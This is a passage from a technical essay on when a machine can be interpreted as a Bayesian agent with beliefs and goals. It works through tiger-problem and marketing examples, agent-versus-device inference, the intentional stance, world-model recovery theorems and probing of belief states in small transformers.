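The five-state tiger controller meets both conditions for the original tiger problem if we assign each lead its correct belief that the tiger is on the left, from 0.030 at −2 to 0.970 at +2. These beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and we have already seen that the controller's actions are optimal.

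### A machine built from Sondik's problem

Biehl and Virgo's own example has infinitely many internal states. They built it from a POMDP that Sondik solved in the 1970s, which Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, explains as a marketing problem. A company can't see whether consumers prefer its brand, but it sees whether they buy. At each step it markets either a luxury or a standard version of its product, and the discount factor is 0.9. Hansen gives these figures:

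| | Action 1 (luxury) | Action 2 (standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an existing preference lasts | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a missing preference appears | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a purchase if consumers now prefer the brand | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a purchase if they don't | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward if consumers preferred the brand before the action | 4 | 0 |
| Reward if they didn't | −4 | −3 |

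The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, and the interpretation map takes $m$ to be the probability that consumers prefer the brand. The machine emits action 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. After action 2 it changes its state to

$$m' = \frac{0.36 + 0.09m}{0.6 + 0.05m} \ \text{ after a purchase}, \qquad m' = \frac{0.04 + 0.01m}{0.4 - 0.05m} \ \text{ after none}.$$

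These formulas are Bayes' rule with the numbers in the right-hand column. If $m$ starts at 0.5, the machine emits action 2. If no purchase follows, $m$ falls to 0.12, just above the switching point, and the machine emits action 2 again. A second step without a purchase takes $m$ to about 0.105, and the machine switches to action 1.

Biehl and Virgo's printed version of the example satisfies the belief condition but not the action condition. When $m = 1$, action 1 would bring a reward of 4 and action 2 would bring none. Later rewards cannot make up this difference, yet the machine emits action 2. For action 1, the printed table also has 0.2 where Hansen has 0.8, both for the chance that a preference lasts and for the chance of a purchase.

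The example works if we use Hansen's probabilities, change the machine's formulas for action 1 to match, and treat the rewards as costs to be minimised. Solving the Bellman equation for this version gives a switch at about 0.119. The marketing story no longer makes much sense, because the luxury version now pays only when consumers don't prefer the brand. However, the definition doesn't require a plausible story.

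### Good machines that fail the test

For the same problem, Hansen's algorithm finds an optimal controller with only three internal states. This controller gets as much reward as the machine that stores $m$ exactly, but no interpretation map lets us interpret it as solving Sondik's problem.

To see why, call the controller's states high, middle and low. In the high state it emits action 2, stays there after a purchase, and moves to the middle state otherwise. A purchase must therefore leave the high state's belief unchanged, and only a belief of 0.663 has this property. Without a purchase, 0.663 becomes 0.127, so the middle state's belief must be 0.127. The controller also emits action 2 in the middle state, and a purchase takes it back to the high state. But Bayes' rule turns 0.127 into 0.613 after a purchase, and the high state requires 0.663.

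The contradiction arises because each state of the controller stands for a range of beliefs with the same optimal plan. Cassandra and colleagues' controller for the four-by-four grid fails in the same way. Biehl and Virgo's definition therefore requires both optimal behaviour and different internal states for any beliefs that Bayes' rule keeps distinct.

Small faults can also change how a machine can be interpreted. Suppose that once in a million steps, on average, a fault moves the tiger controller to one of its five states at random. Any state can then follow any other, so after any possible observation all five must have the same belief, the one that Bayes' rule gives for that observation. Virgo and colleagues conclude more generally that a finite machine has only trivial interpretations unless some of its transitions are impossible. The faulty tiger controller can't be interpreted as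 solving any POMDP, even though the fault barely reduces its reward, because the action condition allows only one action for each belief and the controller has three.

Biehl and Virgo restrict their definition to exact Bayesian updating to keep it simple. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating, which would need some measure of how much error to allow.

### Consistent but wrong

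Neither condition depends on the machine's real environment. If we replace the tiger with the loudspeaker that growls at random, the controller's table and the interpretations it allows stay the same. The controller's belief that a tiger is behind the left-hand door can therefore be consistent but false.

The interpretation can even be wrong about what causes what. In one of Virgo and colleagues' cases, a machine treats its observations as independent draws from a fixed distribution, although in the real environment each observation may depend on earlier ones. In Biehl and Virgo's framework, a machine with no outputs, such as a sealed counter, can have an interpretation in which it believes that its internal states influence the hidden states, although it has no means of affecting anything outside itself.

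This separates their approach from the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that also treats a system's internal states as representing beliefs. According to Biehl and Virgo, work on that principle derives the system's model from the dynamics of its actual environment, so the model can't differ from the environment. They regard this as a special case. Their own approach allows for mistaken beliefs, but this means they can't use the environment to decide between interpretations.

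### Two readings of the tiger controller

We can also read the tiger controller as solving a different tiger problem. Suppose that growls are only 70% reliable and that opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −20 instead of −100. The rewards for opening the other door and for listening are still 10 and −1, and the discount factor is still 0.95. A growl now multiplies the odds by $0.7/0.3$, so the five leads get the beliefs 0.155, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.845. The belief condition still holds, because growls from opposite sides cancel and opening a door resets the belief to 0.5.

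To check the action condition, we first find the policy's value. Let $x$ be its value at lead 0. With the tiger on the left or right, a lead of +1 is worth

$$\begin{aligned}
V(+1, L) &= -1 + 0.95\,[\,0.7\,(10 + 0.95x) + 0.3x\,] = 5.65 + 0.9168x, \\
V(+1, R) &= -1 + 0.95\,[\,0.3\,(-20 + 0.95x) + 0.7x\,] = -6.7 + 0.9358x.
\end{aligned}$$

Therefore

$$x = -1 + 0.95\,[\,0.7\,V(+1, L) + 0.3\,V(+1, R)\,] = 0.8478 + 0.8763x,$$

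which gives $x \approx 6.85$. The table shows the value of taking each action once and then following the two-growl policy.

| Lead | Listen | Open the safer door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.85 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 8.27 | 7.51 |
| 2 | 10.52 | 11.86 |
| 3 | 12.61 | 14.32 |

At larger leads, opening is better for the same reason as in the original problem. The policy takes the better action at every lead, so it is optimal for this problem too.

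The controller's expectations differ between the two interpretations. After a fresh start, the second growl matches the first with probability 0.745 in the original problem and 0.58 in the new one. But the controller outputs only actions, which are the same under both interpretations. Similarly, a person who seems very cautious may fear the tiger greatly and trust their hearing, or fear it less and trust their hearing less.

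Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually avoids part of this ambiguity by assuming the environment is known. In the tiger problem, some ambiguity remains even then. If we fix the reliability at 85% and leave the other rewards unchanged, the two-growl policy is optimal for any penalty between about 29 and 123. With a smaller penalty, the agent should open a door after one growl, and with a larger one, it should wait for a lead of three.

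Two interpretations of a machine can also differ in what they take the hidden state to be. Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that counts how often each of two observations has occurred. Suppose it has counted three growls from the left and one from the right. We can interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that might have any bias. If it began by treating every bias as equally likely, it gives the next growl a probability of $4/6$ of coming from the left. We can also interpret it as deciding between two coins, which give "left" with probability 0.85 and 0.15. Then only the difference between the counts matters, and the probability that the next growl comes from the left is 0.829.

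Virgo and colleagues say that the machine's internal workings can't determine which interpretation is right. They leave open whether something outside the machine could, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

### A reading for every deterministic machine

We can go further and construct an interpretation for any deterministic Moore machine with finitely many possible observations. Let the POMDP's hidden states be copies of the machine's own internal states. At each step, the environment draws an observation at random, with equal chances, and the hidden state changes exactly as the machine's state would:

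$$\kappa(m', o \mid m, a) = \begin{cases} 1/|\mathcal{O}| & \text{if } m' = U(m, o), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward $R(m, a)$ is 1 if $a = \pi(m)$ and 0 otherwise. The interpretation map assigns to each internal state $m$ the belief that the hidden state is $m$ with probability 1.

This meets the belief condition. An agent that is certain the hidden state is $m$ and then observes $o$ must become certain that the new hidden state is $U(m, o)$, which is the state the machine has moved to. Every observation has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule never divides by zero. The action condition also holds. Actions affect neither the hidden state nor the observations, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and in state $m$ only $\pi(m)$ achieves it. With a discount factor of 0.95, the machine has a value of 20, the highest possible.

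For the tiger controller, the hidden state is a five-position dial that random growls turn. The agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches the dial, and there is nothing behind the doors. The same construction works for much worse machines. An agent that always opens the left-hand door without listening has a value of −900 in the tiger problem, but it gets the full 20 in its own copy problem. Hansen's three-state controller, which can't be interpreted as solving Sondik's problem, also solves its own copy problem.

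We therefore learn nothing about a deterministic machine from the fact that some interpretation of it exists. Biehl and Virgo's definition rules anything out only once the POMDP is fixed. They propose calling the machine and the POMDP together an agent, so a single machine can be part of many agents. Someone who finds the machine and wants to know whether it really has goals will need some further reason to prefer one POMDP to another, or to prefer any POMDP to the machine's own table.

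### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues look for that reason in probability theory. They describe a system in two ways. A device is described directly by its policy. An agent has a goal and mostly takes whatever action best serves it. The observer makes a weighted list of each kind and calculates how probable the recorded actions are under each list. If $M_g$ is the probability under the agents and $M_d$ the probability under the devices, and the observer starts with no preference between the two kinds,

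$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

To calculate $M_g$, the observer finds the best actions for every goal on the list. The observer allows for mistakes by assuming that each agent takes a best action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$, and averages over all values of $\varepsilon$. If there is only one best action at each of $T$ steps and the agent always takes it, its record has probability $1/(T+1)$, and each mistake makes the record less probable.

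Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 situations. The experimenters drove the triangle along several paths, and the method favoured these descriptions:

| Path | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
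|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | Device | 11 to 1 |

The slow path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect path to the magenta one. The blue path is much longer and the blue balloon is harder to reach, so a simple device would be less likely to get there.

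On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. If the list contained only agents that kept a single goal, the device description fitted better by a wide margin. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description fitted better by an even wider margin. The result therefore depends on what the observer counts as an agent.

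It also depends on the weights, as a small calculation with the tiger controller shows. Suppose the observer lists 20 agents, which solve the tiger problem with penalties of 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 200. The observer also lists 243 devices, one for each way of assigning the three actions to the five leads. All the members of a list have equal weight, and both lists allow for mistakes in the same way. After a long record only ten agents still fit, those with penalties from 30 to 120, and only one device. The odds in favour of an agent are

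$$\frac{10/20}{1/243} = 121.5.$$

If the observer had also listed 10,000 other goals, none of which fits the record, the fraction of agents that fit would be $10/10{,}020$. The odds would then be about 4 to 1 in favour of a device. Further observation wouldn't change either result, because the remaining agents and the remaining device predict the same actions. Orseau and colleagues point out that, with suitable weights, the influence of the observer's starting assumptions quickly fades as the record grows. This is true of predictions about the next action, but it doesn't help the observer choose between two descriptions that make the same predictions.

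Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call their definition relative. They also consider a less arbitrary weighting, which gives each description the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits as a computer program. This favours short descriptions, but it also lets a device imitate an agent, because the device's program can include a general planner together with the agent's goal. The planner adds only a fixed number of bits, so describing something as an agent rather than a device never saves more than the number of bits needed to describe a planner.

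Taking computing time into account penalises a device that imitates an agent, because the device's planning takes time. The agent's description carries no such penalty for planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice. They offer no independent reason for the number two, so the observer has to decide how large the penalty for planning should be.

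### All the goals for which a policy is optimal

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, rather than whether it is one. They consider every set of beliefs and goals that would fit the system. Unlike Biehl and Virgo, they ignore the system's internal states and use only its policy, so the theorist must know how the system would respond to any sequence of observations. This is far more than a single record could show.

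A teleo-environment can be used in place of a POMDP with rewards. It is an environment that also produces a signal of success or no success at each step, though the system doesn't necessarily know whether it has succeeded. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. The theorist may then describe a system with an optimal policy as believing that it is in that environment and aiming for that kind of success.

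The phrase "at least once" changes how the beliefs must update. In an example from the paper, the first step succeeds with probability 0.9, and the system then enters environment X. Otherwise it enters Y. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. The system can't observe which environment it is in. If it chooses B, it is certain to succeed at least once, while if it chooses A, it does so with probability 0.9. The optimal system must therefore act as if it were in Y, even though an ordinary Bayesian belief gives X a probability of 0.9.

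McGregor and colleagues call the appropriate update value-laden filtering. The system updates its belief on its action and observation, and also on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, whether or not that is true. If $\bot$ stands for "no success", the new belief is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_s P(s', o, \bot \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s, s''} P(s'', o, \bot \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

Suppose an agent is searching for a prize behind one of two doors. It believes with probability 0.7 that the prize is on the left. A search behind the correct door succeeds with probability 0.8, but the agent never learns whether a search has succeeded. It searches on the left and has time for one more attempt. Ordinary filtering leaves the belief at 0.7, because the agent has observed nothing new. Value-laden filtering gives

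$$b'(\text{left}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3} = \frac{0.14}{0.44} \approx 0.32,$$

so the agent should now search on the right. Searching once behind each door succeeds at least once with probability $0.56 + 0.24 = 0.8$, whereas searching twice on the left succeeds with probability only 0.672.

McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible history, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. Rewards in a POMDP don't need such a correction, because they add up and a reward already earned doesn't reduce the worth of the next one.

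Changing the goal slightly lets a theorist attribute ordinary Bayesian beliefs to the agent. The environment stays the same except that success can occur only once, a change the paper calls single-success truncation. In the prize example, after searching on the left, the agent gives probability 0.56 to having already succeeded, 0.14 to having missed a prize on the left, and 0.30 to a prize on the right. It has nothing more to gain if it has already succeeded, so it searches on the right. This description fits the same policy as the earlier one, but does not treat the agent as assuming failure.

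The paper's other main result is that a policy is the unique optimum of some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If a random policy is optimal, the deterministic policies in the mixture must be optimal too, so it can't be the only optimum.

Conversely, for a deterministic policy we can construct an environment that sends random observations. As long as every action so far has matched the policy, each step brings success with probability one half. After the first mismatch, success is impossible. An agent that follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, and any agent that could ever depart from it has a lower chance. This construction is the counterpart for policies of the earlier copied-machine construction for internal states.

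McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) conclude in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that their work casts doubt on Orseau and colleagues' assumption that behaviour can, at least in principle, distinguish agents from other systems. The result does show that no kind of deterministic behaviour is unique to agents. But Orseau and colleagues compare weighted descriptions, and the same behaviour can be easier to describe one way than another. Their method still gives an answer when every device has some goal that fits, although the answer then depends entirely on the weights.

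McGregor and colleagues have no way to rank the descriptions that fit a machine. Their framework permits describing a thermostat as believing that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. They doubt that such a description would ever be useful, and say that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the missing part involves limited memory and computing power.

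McGregor and colleagues' first results on limited memory show that value-laden filtering can fail. It still works for a restricted class of policies if the class allows splicing, which means following one policy up to a particular history and then continuing with another. The absent-minded driver can't splice policies because he has to use the same rule at both junctions. In the version of the problem they study, the only optimal memoryless policy is random, and they prove that no description of that policy's beliefs and goals follows value-laden filtering.

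Their account also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A teleo-environment can't represent this difference because it specifies only what the world might be like and what counts as success. McGregor and colleagues think explaining a system's delays and errors would require a theory of how it represents its beliefs, and that such a theory would need considerably more mathematics.

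## Judging from behaviour what is inside the agent

Many different machines can carry out the same policy, so an observer who sees only actions can't tell which machine produced them. The observer can still rule out some machines, because a real machine has a limited size.

### A table and a counter

Two different machines can follow the two-growl policy in the tiger problem. The first is the five-state counter. The second is a lookup table that lists an action for every possible sequence of growls. It stores the growls so far and outputs the action listed for that sequence. The two machines act identically for as many steps as the table covers.

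The table soon becomes larger than the counter. Over $T$ steps the table has $2^T - 1$ rows, and each row takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits to specify one of three actions. The counter needs an action for each of its five states and a next state for each of the ten combinations of state and growl, for a total of $5 \log_2 3 + 10 \log_2 5 \approx 31$ bits.

| Steps covered | Rows in the table | Size of the table (bits) | Size of the counter (bits) |
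|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 24 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 49 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,621 | 31 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.66 million | 31 |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{30}$ | 31 |

For up to four steps, the table is the smaller machine. For 300 steps, it would need about $2 \times 10^{90}$ rows, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A single run shows only one row of the table per step, so a fixed script could have produced it. A better test is to feed the machine 100 growls, each chosen by a coin toss. A table with a billion rows for sequences of that length would have less than a 1 in $10^{21}$ chance of containing the right one. A machine that keeps responding correctly to such sequences almost certainly uses the same instructions for many different histories.

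Counting descriptions leads to the same conclusion. There are $3^{1{,}048{,}575}$ deterministic policies over 20 steps, but fewer than $2^{1000}$ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits. So almost no policy has such a short description, and any policy that does must have some regularity that allows it. The two-growl policy has one because all the growl sequences fall into five classes.

A size limit doesn't determine what kind of regularity the machine uses. The counter doesn't store how reliable the growls are or how bad a mauling is. A planner that stored those numbers, updated a belief and searched for the best action would take far more than 31 bits, so a preference for small machines favours the counter in this problem. The planner gains an advantage when one machine has to handle many problems. If the growls are only 65% reliable, for example, the agent has to wait for a lead of five,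 which takes a different counter. A collection of counters grows with the number of problems, while a planner can take the probabilities and rewards as inputs and run the same program every time.

### The agent structure problem

Altair tries to turn this idea into mathematics in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a LessWrong post that builds on a 2022 post by John Wentworth. Altair quotes Garrabrant's short version of the question: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

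Agent-like behaviour here means steering the world towards some outcome in a wide range of environments. Altair's working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that starts out uninformed and updates on observations, a planning module that proposes actions and uses the model to predict their results, and a representation of values used to select among those results.

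A policy receives observations and returns actions, and the boundary between policy and environment is sharp. Altair runs every policy in some class in every environment in another class for $T$ steps and scores each policy's overall performance. Altair first removes the policies that fall short of ideal performance by more than $\varepsilon$, then those whose description is longer than $\ell$. The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables.

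Let $S(\pi)$ be the policy's degree of agent structure, from 0 for a table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair would like a function $f$ such that every policy that passes both filters satisfies

$$S(\pi) \ge f(\ell, \varepsilon, T),$$

with $f$ approaching 1 as the runs get longer, the shortfall gets smaller and the permitted description gets shorter. Someone who knew a machine's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have. The limit needs some care. If $\ell$ is too small, no policy performs well, so $\ell$ has to leave room for at least one true agent. The limit may also depend on the order in which the three quantities change, or fail to exist.

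None of this is proved. Altair says it isn't yet a conjecture, because most of the objects, including $S$, are undefined. The choice of environments also matters a lot. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that followed the left-hand wall would always reach the end, but nobody would call it an agent. The tiger counter is another example, since it is small and optimal but contains no planner. Altair thinks some version of the claim is probably true, but would be just as excited by a disproof, which would be a policy that performs well everywhere and has no agent structure.

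### Recovering a world model from choices between goals

One of the weaker theorems Altair suggests is that policies that perform well end up containing a model of their environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a result of this kind. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for several things, including models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators. Richens, Abel and colleagues use it for an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities with a known limit on the error.

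They are responding to an old argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the world is its own best model, so that an intelligent agent needs no internal one. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Environment:** it has finitely many states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- **Goals:** a basic goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained in order or joined by "or". The depth $n$ of a goal is the length of its longest chain.
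- **Agent:** it accepts any goal of depth up to $n$ and follows a deterministic policy for it. Its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

The proof recovers each transition probability by having the agent choose between two goals. Suppose the doors in the tiger problem are glass, so the agent can see the tiger, and suppose the visible state also includes the side the last growl came from. We want to know how often the agent hears a growl from the left when the tiger is on the left. A trial begins whenever the tiger is on the left and the last growl came from the right. The agent then listens.

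We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can open the left-hand door first and then complete 20 trials with at most $r$ growls from the left, or open the right-hand door first and then complete 20 trials with more than $r$. The agent has no deadline and can always return to the starting situation, so its chances of success depend only on the reliability of the growls. Its first action shows which of the two it has chosen.

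| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ left growls | Chance of more than $r$ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.170 | 0.830 | Open right |
| 16 | 0.352 | 0.648 | Open right |
| 17 | 0.595 | 0.405 | Open left |
| 18 | 0.824 | 0.176 | Open left |

An optimal agent switches doors at $r = 17$, which gives an estimate of $17/20 = 0.85$. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may choose either alternative when the worse one is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at $r = 16$ and $r = 17$, so the agent could switch at 16, 17 or 18, and the estimate would lie between 0.80 and 0.90.

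In general, if $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Each trial uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one, so a goal of depth $n$ allows $N = (n-1)/2$ trials. The bound is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$, the standard deviation of a frequency measured over $N$ trials, divided by $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. With $P = 0.85$ and $\delta = 0.2$, it is 0.056 at depth 101 and 0.0056 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives an error of at most 0.016 at depth 10,001. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If $P = 0.001$, the bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

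We can infer probabilities from an agent's behaviour only if it has long-range goals. An agent whose goals extend only to the next step has to know which action is more likely to work, but not by how much. It makes the same choice whether the actions' chances of success are 0.6 and 0.4 or 0.9 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract a useful bound on these probabilities from such an agent.

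They also tested a simplified version of the method on a trained agent, in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent broke the theorem's assumption, because at every depth it failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound does. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, at least in an environment this small.

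The word "contain" in the paper's title is easy to misread. The method uses only the policy, so it gives the same result for any two machines with the same policy. A huge lookup table, with a row for every combination of history and goal, would contain a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for example to plan, so we can't use it to determine which of our two machines we have.

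The two-growl controller's behaviour fits growls of either 85% or 70% reliability, depending on the penalties we assume, because it has only one goal and that goal is unstated. If an agent accepts many goals that we choose, its responses can distinguish between the two reliabilities. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this method starts from known goals and infers the environment.

The method can also recover mistaken beliefs. If the agent pursues its goals well by the standards of its own model, accurate or not, the same procedure returns that model instead of the real probabilities, with the same bound on the error. To interpret the result, we have to decide whether it is more plausible that the agent succeeds in the world or that it acts consistently on its beliefs.

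### When the agent can't see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions: that the agent sees the state and that it never acts at random.

Random choices make the estimate worse. An agent with $\delta = 0.5$ could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin and reveal nothing, so the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. With $N$ trials, the bound becomes

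$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{N}} + \frac{2L}{3N} + \frac{1}{N}, \qquad L = \ln \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P = 0.85$, $\delta = 0.2$ and 100 trials, this is about 0.067.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler questions are enough if the agent is deterministic. Richens and colleagues' goals combine a huge number of alternatives, since 17 of 20 growls can come from the left in many different orders. Cifuentes needs only two chains per goal. In the glass-door problem, we could let the agent choose between hearing one misleading growl in one trial, with probability 0.15, and 11 correct growls in 11 trials, with probability $0.85^{11} \approx 0.167$. An optimal agent prefers the 11 correct growls. If we ask for 12, the probability falls to 0.142 and the agent prefers the misleading growl. From these two answers, we can tell that the reliability is between 0.844 and 0.853.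 As the chains get longer, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than in the original theorem.

The extension to hidden states looks almost too strong, because it applies even if every state produces the same observation and the agent learns nothing while it acts. Cifuentes explains that, because there is no deadline, an agent that acts completely at random will eventually finish all its trials without noticing. Its chance of success depends only on the transition probability, just as it would if the agent could see the states. The agent therefore has only one decision to make, its first action, and to get that right it must already have the correct probability.

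This works because the goals refer to hidden states. A goal might concern where the tiger goes after the agent opens a door, even though the agent never finds out. Whoever trained such an agent would have to see the tiger to score the agent. Cifuentes warns that the result fails if goals refer only to observations, since an agent whose observations never vary can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind them. The same problem can arise when observations do vary. If we add the tiger's previous position to the hidden state, no goal about growls could reveal how that position changes, because it doesn't affect the growls. Cifuentes leaves open which transition probabilities can still be recovered when goals refer to observations.

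He also cautions that wandering at random is optimal only because there is no penalty for delay. With such a penalty, the best strategy would depend on what the agent can see, and the theorem might no longer hold. Most problems in the POMDP literature penalise delay through a discount factor, so the result doesn't apply to them directly.

### Belief geometry in transformers

A researcher who can inspect an agent's internals doesn't have to rely on its behaviour. Much of the recent work on beliefs inside neural networks builds on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024). A transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It reads a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and gives a probability for each possible next one. At every position, it carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer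 to layer.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with known hidden states. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. After any sequence, Bayes' rule gives the correct belief about the hidden state, as in a POMDP without actions. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that Mess3 can produce form a fractal. The network was trained only to predict the next token and never received these beliefs.

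The researchers then looked for the beliefs in the residual stream, which had 64 numbers per position. They used linear regression to find the weighted sums of those numbers that came closest to the correct beliefs, a method called a linear probe. The resulting points reproduced the fractal.

A flexible enough probe can find patterns that the network doesn't have, so the controls matter. When Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, it did about as well. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

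A second process tests whether the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. It produces two random bits followed by a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Many of its 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions further ahead. The network still represented these beliefs differently. The distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). For this process, the researchers had to combine all the layers to find the beliefs, because the last layer alone didn't contain them, presumably since the network needs only the next-token prediction by that point.

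### Networks that predict interacting agents

Ehrlich and colleagues extended this work to sequences produced by two agents that each receive the other's output. In the main experiment, one agent had three internal states and the other had two. A four-layer transformer with 120 numbers per position learned to predict eight-step sequences of their joint signals.

The second agent's part of the belief also has to cover its latest action, so a joint belief about this pair needs $3 \times 4 - 1 = 11$ numbers, while separate beliefs about the two agents need only $2 + 3 = 5$. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that separate beliefs lose nothing if the agents start out independent and the observer sees all their signals.

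By the end of training, linear probes recovered both agents' beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992 on sequences not used to fit the probes. That figure alone is less impressive than it seems, because when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the two agents' roles, the probes already reached 0.83 or more before any training, probably because even an untrained network retains much of a short sequence. A linear probe can sometimes recover beliefs from stored observations alone. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem only listens, and a table stores each growl as $+1$ for left or $-1$ for right. The log-odds that the tiger is on the left are 1.735 times the sum of the stored numbers, so a linear probe would recover them perfectly, although the table never adds the numbers up.

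The comparison with controls is more informative. Probes for shuffled beliefs failed completely throughout training, and probes for the belief two steps earlier did clearly worse than probes for the current belief. The error of the probes for the true beliefs fell by a factor of 40 to 280 during training.

To test whether the network uses these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent in the residual stream with the corresponding belief from a different sequence, and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. They compared the network's output with what Bayes' rule predicts for the new combination. In the main experiment, the edit moved the output about 98% of the way from the output expected if the edit had no effect to the predicted one. When they wrote in a mixture of the old and new beliefs, the output moved to the corresponding intermediate prediction.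 A network that had only memorised particular cases probably wouldn't behave this way.

The edits worked only when the researchers fitted a map from beliefs to the residual stream. Reversing the probes, which map the other way, was not enough. The probes had sometimes found small patterns that matched the beliefs but had little effect on the output.

Editing also failed in some cases. Two of the loops included a different two-state process, and in one of them, changing the belief about its partner left the output further from the target than making no edit, with a score of −41%. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why.

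They then increased the number of agents. In a version of the game of telephone, a central hub passes each agent's signal to the next agent in a circle. Each agent has nine combinations of internal state and latest action, so the network needs at most $8N$ numbers to track $N$ agents separately and up to $9^N - 1$ to track them jointly. For five agents, those limits are 40 and 59,048.

The researchers estimated how many numbers the trained networks used by counting the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the residual stream. With three, four and five agents, the count was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. Joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions, 2.5 to 11 times as many. The measured counts are below $8N$ because a few directions carry most of the variation. The method can miss features that share directions, so it doesn't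 measure the total information in the network.

For another pair of agents, hiding one agent's signals raises the number of directions the observer needs from 8 to about 22, because the observer can no longer update the two beliefs separately. The trained networks showed the same trend, averaging 16 directions when they received both streams and 27 or 28 when they received only one. The number rose in all ten comparisons.

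### From predictors to policies

All these networks are small, and their training data come from artificial processes whose correct beliefs the researchers can calculate. Nobody knows the correct beliefs for a large language model trained on human text. Ehrlich and colleagues consider finding beliefs without this knowledge the most important next step. It is also unclear which beliefs to look for, because the same stream can be split into interacting agents in more than one way.

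Another limit is that the networks predict agents and don't act themselves. A predictor outputs probabilities, which researchers can compare directly with the probabilities a belief implies.

The two-growl controller offers no such comparison, because its actions fit both 85% and 70% reliability. A probe fitted to its lead would recover the log-odds perfectly for either reliability, multiplying the lead by 1.735 for 85% or by 0.847 for 70%. Editing the controller wouldn't help either, because changing its lead from 1 to 2 makes it open a door, as it should under both interpretations. Probing and patching can show that the controller keeps a running count and acts on it, but not how strongly it believes that the tiger is on the left.

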